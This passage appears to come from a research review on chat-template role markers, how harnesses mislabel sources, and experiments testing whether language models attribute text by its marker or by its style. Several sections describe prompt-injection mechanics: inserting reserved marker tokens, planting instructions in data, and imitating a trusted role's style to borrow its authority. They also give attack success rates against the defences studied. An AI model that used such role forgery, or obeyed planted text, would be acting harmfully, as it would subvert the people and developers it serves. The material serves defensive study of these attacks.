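The chat template then joins the messages together. In the format of Meta's Llama 3 models, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, reproduce, every message starts with a header. This consists of a token that opens the header, the name of the role and a token that closes the header. Another token ends the turn. With the markers in italics, the example in this style becomes:

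> *start of text*, *system header*, the developer's instructions, *end of turn*, *user header*, the request, *end of turn*, *assistant header*, the call to the tool, *end of turn*, *tool header*, the draft, *end of turn*, *assistant header*, *start of reasoning*, the notes, *end of reasoning*, the list of errors, *end of turn*, *user header*, leave them as they are, *end of turn*, *assistant header*

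The last assistant header has nothing after it, which prompts the model to write a reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who run open models, warns that without this header a model may continue the user's message.

The choice of markers is arbitrary. Hugging Face compares two models trained from the same base. One model's format puts a pair of tokens around each user message and gives the assistant's text no header, while the other's starts every turn with a token that identifies the speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers.

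OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use a format called harmony, in which reasoning is part of the assistant role. According to the cloud company Modal, the assistant has one channel for reasoning, one for tool calls and plans, and one for answers to the user. The model chooses the channel by writing specific tokens, so the model itself marks which text is reasoning and which is its answer. Software normally sets the role, however. According to OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models, reprinted in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, the application always sets it.

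### How the markers get their meaning

Role markers began as a typing convention. Ye and colleagues recall that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it just continued the text. To get an answer, people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and the model continued with a reply because it had seen dialogues in its training data. In 2022 ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with markers that software inserts. Developers later added markers for tools and reasoning as they needed them.

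A role marker can be a reserved token, a separate entry in the model's vocabulary that only the software should be able to insert, whereas anyone can type "User:". If a user types the marker's characters, the provider's software can split them into several ordinary tokens, which the model reads differently. But an attacker could insert the reserved token if a program writes out the whole conversation as plain text and converts it to tokens without filtering. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a marker an attacker inserts is identical to a legitimate one.

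A reserved token means nothing to the model until training gives it a use. Developers train the model on many conversations in its template, and usually score only its predictions of the assistant's tokens. Training adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 1 if token xₜ belongs to the assistant's answer or reasoning, and 0 if it belongs to anyone else. In the example, the model would learn to predict the list of errors from the draft and the request, but not to predict "leave them as they are". The token that ends the assistant's turn usually counts too, which teaches the model when to stop.

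The model therefore learns what kind of text follows an assistant header, which isn't the same as learning that it wrote the text. The text often comes from another source. In *ASIDE* (2025), for example, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on replies written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model can also still write like a user, because its original training on documents scored its prediction of every token.

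Developers use further training to teach the model whose instructions to follow. They usually rank the roles, write conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked text (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025, *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*). For example, the user might ask the model only to check a draft that contains the words "publish this now".

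There is less agreement about where the model's own words rank. Modal gives the order for gpt-oss, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Kariyappa and Suh put the model's replies at the bottom, below outside data. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) puts them above the user's messages so that the model can build on its earlier output. The gpt-oss order seems the most sensible for the draft-checking assistant, which should trust its own list of errors more than a note in the file but should not treat anything it wrote as permission to publish. These rankings don't establish whether models go by the markers after such training.

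### How the harness can lose or change a source

A model produces tokens until the harness stops it, normally at the end-of-turn token. If the assistant writes "leave them as they are" before that token, the record correctly places the words in the assistant's turn. If the harness failed to stop it, however, the model could write a user header followed by the same words. The sequence would be identical to one in which the user had written them, so the model could not detect the mistake by rereading it.

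Some roles also cover more than one source. OpenAI's 2024 rules used the user role both for what end users type and for any other data the model should receive. If a program pastes the draft below the user's request, both have the same role and only the wording separates them. Anthropic's API sends tool results inside user messages, though in blocks labeled as tool results. It also joins consecutive messages from the same role into one turn, according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*. If two colleagues each send a message before Claude replies, the role marker doesn't show where one message ends and the other begins.

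A user's words can also arrive under another role. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting developers add system messages partway through a conversation. *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* suggests using them to pass on what a user types while Claude is still running tools. If the user typed "leave them as they are" while the assistant was reading the draft, the harness could add a system message reporting that the user had sent this. The role marker would then attribute the user's words to the developer, and only the surrounding sentence would show that they came from the user.

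This doesn't work well on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were trained to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and Anthropic warns that they may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result. They can therefore mistake a harness's accurate report of the source for a forgery. For these two models, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in the user message that carries the tool result.

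The template can be wrong even when the list of messages is right. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on gpt-oss, lists differences between the harmony format OpenAI published and the template distributed with the model, mostly in how they handle tool calls.

Many harnesses also delete earlier reasoning. vLLM's *harmony_utils*, part of a program for running open models, removes any reasoning that came before the latest final answer, because this is the input format harmony models are meant to receive. If the assistant had noted in its reasoning that the errors looked deliberate, its context would later contain the list but not the note. The deleted reasoning is the closest thing in a model's context to the traces of mental work that help people recognise their own ideas.

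Anthropic's newer models can keep earlier reasoning, and the software checks unusually strictly where it came from. The interface returns the reasoning to the developer as encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block is tied to the system prompt, tools and messages that preceded it, and on some models to the customer's account. If the developer changes an earlier message, the software rejects the request or drops the block. It also drops blocks from models whose reasoning the current model can't read. Open models generally lack this protection, and Hugging Face shows developers how to write the first words of a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there.

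Compaction, which summarises older turns, removes more of the record than any other step. As of May 2026, the default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* has instructions for Claude to write down the state of the task, the next steps, what it has learned and anything else that would help it continue, but no instruction to record who said what. Developers can replace the prompt with one that includes this instruction.

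The summary also needs a role, which varies between programs. Anthropic's version can put the summary in an assistant message. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway that connects applications to models from several companies and inserts the summary as system text for some of them. The sentence "the user wants the errors kept" could therefore appear as the model's own words or as an instruction from the developer, depending on which program shortened the conversation.

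Some information can be lost before the summary is written. In TanStack's *Compaction*, a guide to a software library, the sample code turns each message into a line with the name of the role, a colon and the text, like the typed labels of 2020. If a line of the draft began with "user:", the summarising model could mistake it for something the user said. The code also leaves the text blank for any message whose contents aren't stored as a simple string, so the summary may omit what that message contained.

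A person can correct a bad summary only if the original survives. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, shortens only what the model reads and keeps the full history. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, people aren't meant to interpret. A developer can't read the item to check that it attributes words to the right sources, and would need to have saved the earlier messages.

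A role marker guarantees only that some piece of software put the text in that role. The model may not have written the assistant's messages, a person may not have written the user's, and the model may ignore the marker. To find out whether the harness or the model was at fault in Dwyer's incident, an investigator would need the exact tokens that Claude read. The chat window wouldn't be enough, because the harness also controls what appears there.

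### Putting the source on every token

An ordinary language model converts a given word into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the word comes from the user or from a file. The model then has to infer the word's role from a header, which in a long draft may be thousands of tokens earlier. Several research groups have tried to encode the role in every token instead.

The simplest method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), learns one list of numbers for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes a version with four roles (system, user, data and output) and adds a second set of learned numbers for each. Wang and colleagues changed the position numbers that mark the order of tokens, leaving a gap in the numbering between the last system token and the first user token. Models trained this way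 separated the two roles substantially better.

ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. They compared it with ISE and with ordinary markers on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, none of which they trained on attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored high if it obeyed the unrelated instruction only when it appeared among the instructions. ASIDE scored between 12 and 44 percentage points higher than ordinary markers, while ISE brought no consistent improvement.

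Results from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, suggest why. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe distinguished instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method. In later layers, its accuracy with ISE fell to about what it was with ordinary markers, but its accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher. The rotation also affected the model's behavior, as the ASIDE model obeyed planted instructions almost twice as often when the researchers gave them the embeddings of real ones.

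ASIDE also made the models harder to attack, though unevenly. In one test with instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. In another, with less familiar attacks, it fell from 45% to 36%, but almost all of the drop came from two models, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the other four, the average was 50% with ordinary markers and 49% with ASIDE. All the tests used a single request and reply, so the models had no earlier assistant text to confuse with anyone else's.

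If the role fades as it passes through the layers, another remedy is to add it again at each one. Kariyappa and Suh did this with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest, this added about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total. They then used the models' internal calculations to search for wording that would make the models print "hacked!". These attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than against models using earlier methods of marking roles. But the design gives system and user instructions the same label, so it was not meant to help a model tell those two apart.

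Zhang and colleagues have separate labels for the system, the model's earlier tokens, the user and untrusted data. They add the label to each token's embedding, and also let it control attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The strength of the connection from token i to an earlier token j is

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first term is the ordinary attention score, which measures how well token i's query vector, qᵢ, matches token j's key vector, kⱼ, scaled by the vectors' dimension d. The second term, B, depends only on the two tokens' labels. It starts out strongly negative where assistant or user tokens attend to untrusted data, so those connections are almost zero until training adjusts it.

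Without a defence, Llama 3 8B followed between 17% and 33% of the planted instructions in four sets of tests. Zhang and colleagues report that their design reduced these rates to near zero, with replies to ordinary requests about as good as the original model's. A low rate is also possible without changing the model. An existing method that screens the input with a separate detector missed at most 2.3% of the attacks in any set.

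The labels in their training data also make the task easier than it would be in practice. Only the planted instruction was labeled untrusted, and the document around it had the same label as the user's words. A real harness can't identify which sentence of the document is the attack, so it would have to label the whole document untrusted, and a model that can barely attend to the document can't find the errors in it. The separate label for the model's own tokens is the part of the design most relevant to source monitoring, but the main experiments measure resistance to attacks and general usefulness, not whether the model can tell its own words from the user's.

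## Do models go by the role marker or by how the text sounds?

A reader can attribute a passage by tag, relying on the role marker that names its source, or by content, relying on its style, topic or position in the conversation. For example, "Leave them as they are" sounds like a user, and a numbered list of typos sounds like an assistant. The two methods usually agree, so a model that handles ordinary conversations well could be using either. To find out which, researchers have to test it on passages where the marker and the content point to different sources.

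### People name whoever would say such a thing

Psychologists have long done this with people. In one kind of experiment, a doctor and a lawyer each make some statements that suit their own profession and some that suit the other's. People who can't remember who made a statement tend to name the person whose profession it suits. Psychologists call this schema-based guessing, where a schema is a person's general knowledge of what to expect. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reports that Bayen and her colleagues showed that such expectations seem to affect people's guesses rather than their memory for the source.

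*The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) describes a similar experiment with a young and an old speaker. Each speaker presented equal numbers of statements that people expect from the young and statements they expect from the old. Participants didn't know the speakers' ages while studying the statements, so stereotypes couldn't have affected how they stored the link between speaker and statement. When they couldn't remember who had presented a statement, they still attributed it to the speaker of the expected age more often than chance.

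Guessing the expected speaker is sensible outside the laboratory. If a person remembers who said half the statements and names the expected speaker for 80% of the rest, they will be right about 90% of the typical statements and 60% of the untypical ones. When speakers say typical things only half the time, as in the experiment, the person averages 75%, the same as if they had tossed a coin whenever they couldn't remember. When speakers say typical things 90% of the time, the person averages 87%.

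Wulff reports that people who notice a pattern during an experiment, such as one speaker making most of the statements of one kind, base their guesses on it. They rely on stereotypes mainly when they haven't noticed a pattern.

Labels influence people who can see them. When Bell and colleagues asked participants to rate product claims from −3 to +3, believable claims scored 0.7 points lower with the label "Advertisement" than with the testing institute's name. After the ten-minute task, when the labels were gone, the difference was less than 0.3. People seem to rely more on content once the label is gone. A language model normally still has the label in its context, so if it relies on content, forgetting isn't the reason.

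### What models learn when researchers teach them roles

Training offers a better explanation. As a simplified example, suppose a model decides whether text comes from the user by calculating

score = w₁ × marker + w₂ × style,

where each cue is +1 if it points to the user and −1 if it doesn't. If marker and style always agree in the training data, a model that uses only the marker (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) gives the same answers as one that uses only style (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1). Nothing in the training favours the first over the second.

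Wang and colleagues suspected that models trained to follow the right source can learn to go by how the text sounds instead of by its role marker. In the usual training and test data, the instructions a model should disregard appear only in the user role, so a model can do well by learning what such instructions look like, without checking their role.

The first test used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice, and an added sentence lifted the restriction. Developers, who write the system prompt, are entitled to lift it, but users aren't. The original model refused 74% of the time when the added sentence was in the system prompt and 100% when it was in the user's message. After training meant to teach it the ranking of roles, the model refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the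 system prompt and 99.8% when it was in the user's message. The training made the model refuse more often but almost erased the difference between the two roles.

For their main experiments, they used a simpler setting in which system text is always an instruction and user text is always data. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples covering 50 system tasks. Every user message was harmless, but a reader could take it as either data or a request. In one example, the system prompt asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

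The researchers then tested the original and trained models on password checking, with user messages meant to divert them from the task. The training examples contained no such messages, so the trained model couldn't have learned from them what a diversion looks like. Across four sets of tests, the original model gave the right response 0% to 10% of the time, and the trained model 33% to 90%.

In one of the remaining failures, the model carried out a grammar check that the user's message asked for. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in its training data, so the model might have been identifying instructions by the type of task. To test this, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that goes by the role marker should then reply differently, but the trained model's replies stayed largely the same.

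When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, the scores rose to between 72% and 96%, but the new model had learned a different shortcut. Many real system prompts begin with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main task. When the researchers put remarks like these before the main instruction, the model often followed the user's message instead. In one set of tests, the first inserted remark cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Such remarks did much less harm when they came after the main instruction.

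The model seemed to treat whatever came closest to the start of the text as the instruction. The meaning of the remarks might also have confused it, so the researchers tested distance alone. In one version they replaced the remarks with blank tokens, and in another they left the text as it was and changed only the tokens' position numbers. In both versions, the further the main instruction was from the start, the less reliably the model treated it as an instruction.

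More varied examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expected that fixing one shortcut would only expose the next, so they put a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. After trying several sizes, they chose a gap of 512 positions for Llama and 256 for a second model, Gemma 2 9B.

With the original 2,300 examples, the gap helped most on the harder tests. On one set, Llama's score rose from 33% to 62% and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. On another, Llama gained only four points, reaching 37%, and Gemma rose from 37% to 50%. Llama's score on one of the easier sets fell from 90% to 85%. Fine-tuning the marker tokens barely helped Llama on the harder sets. The gap also helped when general remarks preceded the instruction, and it changed accuracy on ordinary password requests by at most two points.

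The remedy makes position a better cue to the role, but doesn't necessarily make the model rely on the marker. A single gap can separate one system message from the user message that follows it, as in the experiments, but not all the alternating user, assistant and tool messages in the draft-checking conversation. The experiments also used small models with only brief extra training. A large model trained on far more varied conversations may learn to use the markers better, but these results show that good scores on familiar tests wouldn't prove that it had.

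### A probe for each role

A model might also register a role correctly but not use it. Someone who sees only its replies can't tell this from a failure to register the role, so Ye and colleagues used linear probes to examine the model's internal activations.

The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of web text, making five copies of each and marking them as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The copies had identical words, so the probe could tell them apart only by the markers' effect on the model's activations. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data because questions usually come from users and deliberation usually appears in the reasoning role. The probe could have learned to recognise those kinds of text without learning anything about the markers.

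The probe could still have used position to tell the roles apart, because an assistant's reply normally comes after its reasoning and so starts later in the sequence. The researchers therefore put random filler in the reasoning before the assistant copies and matching filler at the start of the other copies. They excluded the filler and the markers from the probe's training data.

The probe for a given layer of the model turns the activations for one token, h, into a probability for each role:

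P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the probe learns the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for "reasoning" is the token's reasoning score, and the other roles have scores of their own.

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had answered two questions from a beginner. They ran the conversation through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with all of it marked as a single user message. The table shows the average scores from the middle layer.

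| Text and score | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning: reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions: user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers: assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column shows that the probes work on real dialogue, although they were trained only on web text. A person reading an unmarked transcript would also work out the roles from the style, so the second column isn't evidence of a mistake. The last column is the most important, because the model's reasoning had a user score of only 2% and the assistant's answers only 1%, although the marker assigned all the text to the user.

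Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, using 200 conversations with messages from real users. Each model wrote its own replies so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. When the researchers marked everything as tool output, the users' messages still had user scores of 76% to 88%, and the models' replies had assistant scores of 85% to 98%.

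These scores give the wrong role but often match who generated the text. The model wrote the replies, and gpt-oss-20b wrote the reasoning about tomatoes. If the results carry over to the draft-checking assistant, the paragraph it wrote last week would register internally as assistant text even inside a tool result. Likewise, "Leave them as they are" would register as the user's words even if the assistant had written that sentence in its own turn.

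For system text, position mattered more than the marker, which fits the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the context had a system score near 100%, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. When the researchers placed the model's standard system prompt, with its correct marker, 100 tokens into the sequence, it scored about 5%. They tested this in only one model, and companies train models on system prompts in different ways.

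For security, the consequence is that text that imitates a trusted source can gain that source's authority.

### Does the model act on what the probe measures?

Ye and colleagues conclude that a role marker and a matching style activate the same internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. They also claim that confusion about roles causes models to follow instructions they should ignore. In one experiment, they kept a planted instruction the same and varied only the words around it. Across 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b followed the instruction 2% of the time when its user score was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest.

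Some of the surrounding words stated where the instruction came from, so the researchers also ran a regression that controlled for the stated source. They estimated that the odds of the model following the instruction were still about 1.8 times as high when the user score was ten percentage points higher. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the method to two newer models. They found that role scores detected planted instructions better when the model went on to follow them, though the difference was small for one model.

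These correlations could arise even if the model never uses what the probe measures. The wording might influence the model's decision in some other way and raise the probe's score as a side effect. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried to settle the question in 2026. Mogford first reproduced the paper's main results with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The effects went in the same direction but differed somewhat in size.

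Mogford then tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations without changing the text. The test used 16 requests that the model should refuse, each written once in the style of the model's reasoning and once in plainer language. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but not the model's decisions. Taken alone, this suggests that the score is a side effect.

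A further check undermined that conclusion by showing that the method was too weak to tell whether either direction mattered. Mogford built another direction from the difference between cases in which the model had complied and cases in which it had refused. Steering along this direction should have changed the model's decisions if steering could change them at all. But when Mogford steered the plain versions towards compliance, the compliance rate fell slightly, from 25% to 19%. Steering the reasoning-style versions towards refusal lowered their rate only from 75% to 62%.

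Mogford next tried activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. Replacing the state for the reasoning-style wording with the state for the plain wording reduced compliance from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Mogford also changed only the part of the state that the role probes measure, enlarging the change until it affected behaviour, but this did no more than a random change either.

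Mogford did not reach a conclusion, but thought two observations suggested a side effect. About 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the role probes measure. Among texts in the same style, the reasoning score no longer predicted what the model would do. Neither observation is strong evidence, because the remaining 5% could be what affects the decision, and scores may vary too little within one style to predict anything.

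One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and agreed with much of this. The author described the probe's directions as measurements taken downstream of the model's internal representation of role, so changing them needn't change behaviour. The team's early success with steering had not proved robust. The author said the paper's causal claim is about the confusion itself, and defended it by comparing the approach to instrumental variables, a method from economics. Researchers who can't control a cause directly can vary something that influences it and see whether the outcome changes too. Here, the team varied the words around a fixed instruction.

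The model's decision can't have affected the score, because the researchers measure the score before the model replies. The other possibility is that a third factor affects both. The author argues that this factor would have to respond to real role markers, respond to false statements about the source, and influence whether the model complies, and that anything with all three properties would be the model's perception of the role, or part of it.

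The argument is good but incomplete, because an instrument must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Wording that presents an instruction as the user's might also make it stand out from the rest of the page, which alone could make the model more likely to follow it. Controlling for the stated source reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the wordings also differ in layout and punctuation. The author conceded that the paper's other main experiment, which compared writing styles, is harder to interpret because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

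### Is the marker lost or outweighed?

In the four open models, the signal that distinguishes role markers on neutral text mostly follows style when style and marker conflict. This finding holds whether or not the causal claim is true. The causal claim is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the model's perception of a role.

Ye and colleagues go further and say that role boundaries don't exist in the model's internal representations. The probes can't establish this, because they learned their directions from text with no strong style. When text does have a strong style, that style may have a large effect along those directions and hide the marker's effect, while other directions still preserve the marker clearly. Researchers could check by training a second probe on conversations with deliberately mismatched styles and markers, to see whether it can recover the marker.

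Role markers have some effect. Marking users' messages as tool output raised their tool scores from 0–5% to 9–20%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role around an identical text can also affect a model's behaviour.

The result for reasoning may also be less general than the results for user and assistant text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a plainer account of their work, that the method needs a model whose activations separate the roles linearly. Every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but fewer separated out reasoning. The tomato conversation comes from gpt-oss-20b, which was especially good at separating out reasoning.

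Outside researchers can't run these probes on closed models such as Claude because they have no access to the activations. Ye and colleagues note that the leading closed models now mostly reject imitations of their reasoning, and think this is because the text doesn't sound like the models' own thinking, rather than because of its marker. If that's right, the models have become better at recognizing their own reasoning by its content, and would still mistake a close enough imitation for it.

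## Can a model say which messages in a conversation are its own?

Style can outweigh a role marker when the two conflict, but a model might still use the marker well when nothing contradicts it. Li and colleagues tested this on 25 open models from 14 developers. They put each of 150 neutral descriptions, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page, in the assistant, user and system roles. The descriptions contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. A model could tell the versions apart only by the role header and any formatting its chat template adds.

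The description opened the conversation, followed by a user message with the question of who had written it and three possible answers: the AI assistant ("you"), the user or the system. "You" counted as correct for assistant messages although the models hadn't generated them, so a model that detected this would have had no suitable answer.

### A mark on assistant-role text

Li and colleagues first looked for a trace of the role in the models' activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the description. This gave one point for each version, and they measured the distances (D) between the points. They then calculated

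R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)].

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from both, R is 0.2. They calculated the same kind of ratio for the user version and the system version. They counted a layer as marking the assistant role if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the 75 descriptions they kept for testing.

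Thirteen models had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers, either in the description or where the model starts its answer. Li and colleagues call this mark a self-index and compare it to the signal that lets a singing cricket ignore its own chirps. The comparison is loose because the mark appears on text the model never produced, while the cricket's signal comes from producing the sound.

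The mark is also visible in a model's next-token predictions. In the seven of 13 models that later recognised assistant-role messages as their own, moving a description from an outside role to the assistant role changed these predictions about five times as much as moving it between the user and system roles. In the models with no mark, moving it to the assistant role typically changed them less than half as much.

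### From the mark to the answer

The table shows how often some of the models answered "you". The last column gives the higher of the rates for user and system messages.

| Model | Layers with the mark in the description | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
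| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 of 60 | 3% | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, without reasoning | 40 of 40 | 55% | 54% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B, without reasoning | 0 of 27 | 66% | 59% |

The first four models count as recognising their own messages. The criterion was lenient, since a model only had to answer "you" ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds of message. EXAONE met it despite answering "you" for only one in six assistant messages. Moonlight would score much higher than EXAONE on a test that included only assistant messages, but it also answered "you" for most of the other messages, so it mainly had a bias toward that answer.

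Every model that recognised its own messages had the mark. Li and colleagues calculate that the probability of this would be 0.4% if recognition and the mark were unrelated. Their calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven that recognised their messages are gpt-oss models and two are Qwen3.8 models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. Some connection is also unavoidable, because a model that represents all three versions identically can't give different answers about them. The six models that had the mark but didn't recognise their messages are more informative, because they had information about the role and didn't use it to answer.

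To test whether the other models use the mark, the researchers edited it in six of them, testing one both with and without reasoning. For each layer, they identified the eight directions along which activations differed most between the assistant and user versions. They then ran the assistant version with its values along those directions replaced by values from the user version. The rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every case.

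The opposite edit made the models claim user messages as their own, though less reliably. It closed only 9% of the gap between the two roles in GLM-5.3-Flash, but at least half in the other models. Changing eight random directions had much less effect. The models could still report the last number in the description and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

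Mogford had tried to change a model's behaviour by editing what role probes measure, but the edits had no more effect than random changes. Li and colleagues' edits may have worked because they covered every layer and used values from a matching run. Their descriptions also gave the models no stylistic cues to rely on instead.

### A game in which authorship matters but nobody asks about it

In the draft-checking conversation, nobody asks the assistant who wrote "leave them as they are", but the right action depends on who did. Li and colleagues created a similar situation with a number-guessing game. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. After the rules and an opening remark from the user, one player writes that they are the setter and have chosen a number. If this is an assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is a user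 message, the model should guess.

Before any edits, Qwen3.8-27B, both gpt-oss models and GLM-5.3-Flash took the right role in every trial game they finished. EXAONE and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, which both had small margins on the direct question, acted as the setter almost regardless of who had made the announcement, so the researchers left them out of the rest of the experiment.

Editing the mark changed which role the remaining models took. When the researchers removed it from the assistant's announcement, gpt-oss-20b gave up the setter's role in 36% or 53% of games, depending on the wording of the rules. When they added it to the user's announcement, the model wrongly took that role in 72% or 56%. Across all models and wordings, 13 of the 18 edits moved the role in the predicted direction and the other five had no effect. The edits did not change the role header, so the models may sometimes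 have relied on it instead.

The game is the best evidence that the mark does more than help a model answer questions about authorship. It doesn't show that the mark would outweigh a misleading style, because the announcement sounds equally natural from either player.

### Message order and an empty reasoning block

Conversations rarely start with an assistant message, so Li and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models with a more natural order, in which the user first asked for a short description. Five recognised their own messages, and again none did so without the mark. One of the five, Gemma-4-31B, had identified at most 3% of assistant messages as its own in the main test. The main test's result of seven models out of 25 so depends partly on how the researchers arranged the conversation.

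A model's ability to identify its own messages also depends on formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to each earlier assistant message. When the researchers left this block out, the model's probability of answering "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, it still claimed 63% of its messages. In gpt-oss-20b, hiding two extra tokens that mark an answer lowered the share of messages it claimed from 77% to 61%. Some of what looks like recognition of the assistant role is therefore recognition of its formatting. A harness that removed the empty blocks could make a model less able to identify its own turns.

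All seven models that passed the main test have templates that add something to assistant messages, so the mark may come partly from formatting. The researchers suggest that it forms when developers train models to act as agents, because Qwen3.8-27B has it while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, with the same architecture, don't. But the templates of the two older models don't add the empty block, which could explain some of the difference. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the mark without any extra formatting, and Gemma-4-31B recognised its messages in the natural order without such formatting.

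### A word the model writes either way

Li and colleagues varied the role assigned to text that the models hadn't generated. Ranjan and colleagues instead asked models about words they had generated in a task where the role marker on the reply did not help.

In each trial, the user's message gives a first word and either a second word or a blank. The model copies the second word or generates one to fill the blank. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, a guide to the software that ran the experiments, reproduces some replies from Gemma 3 12B. The replies containing "rough", which the model generated, and "sweet", which it copied, have the same form, and both are assistant-role text. To tell the two words apart later, the model has to check whether the user's message contained the word or a blank.

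The six models correctly identified every word they had generated in the same trial, but their results for supplied words make this less impressive. When the parts of the task came in separate messages, Gemma 3 12B attributed only 48% of supplied words correctly. It would have scored the same if it could identify the source of 48% of the words and answered "internal" (self-generated) for the rest. The models leaned towards "internal" in eight of the 12 combinations of model and procedure.

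Some of the errors came from miscopying rather than from misjudging the source. Models sometimes wrote a different word from the one supplied, as Gemma 3 12B did 63% of the time when it had to do the whole task in one reply. If a model then said that the word was its own, it was arguably right, but the scoring counted this as an error.

In the delayed test, the models saw only the first word of each pair. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the supplied ones, on average.

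### How much of this is guessing?

Ranjan and colleagues didn't fit a multinomial model, but a simple version of one can be applied to their averages. Suppose that the models remember the source of a word with probability d, whichever source it came from, and otherwise guess "external" with probability e. Then

P("external" | supplied word) = d + (1 − d)e = 0.763

P("external" | own word) = (1 − d)e = 0.615.

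Subtracting the second line from the first gives d ≈ 0.15, so e ≈ 0.615 / 0.85 ≈ 0.72. On this calculation, the models identified the source of about 15% of the words without guessing, and guessed "external" for nearly three quarters of the rest.

We have to assume equal memory because two proportions can't determine three unknowns. New words in the test would have given a separate measure of guessing, as they do in experiments with people, but every test word came from the earlier pairs. The bias doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal memory. If the models remembered the source of supplied words only, e would be 0.62, and if they remembered it for their own words only, e would be 0.76. Guessing evenly between the two sources couldn't produce these results, because accuracy for the models' own words was below 50%.

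Ranjan and colleagues argue that the source-monitoring framework predicts the advantage for supplied words, because perceived items leave richer detail in memory. Their argument is unconvincing because the estimated guessing bias can explain the whole advantage, and text in a model's context has none of the sensory detail that distinguishes a heard word from an imagined one.

With feedback, average accuracy was 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for self-generated ones. The same calculation gives d ≈ 0.13 and e ≈ 0.50. On average, feedback removed the bias but left source memory about the same. Ranjan and colleagues thought that feedback had done more than shift the models' preference for one answer. That may be true of individual models, but it isn't visible in the averages.

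### What the averages hide

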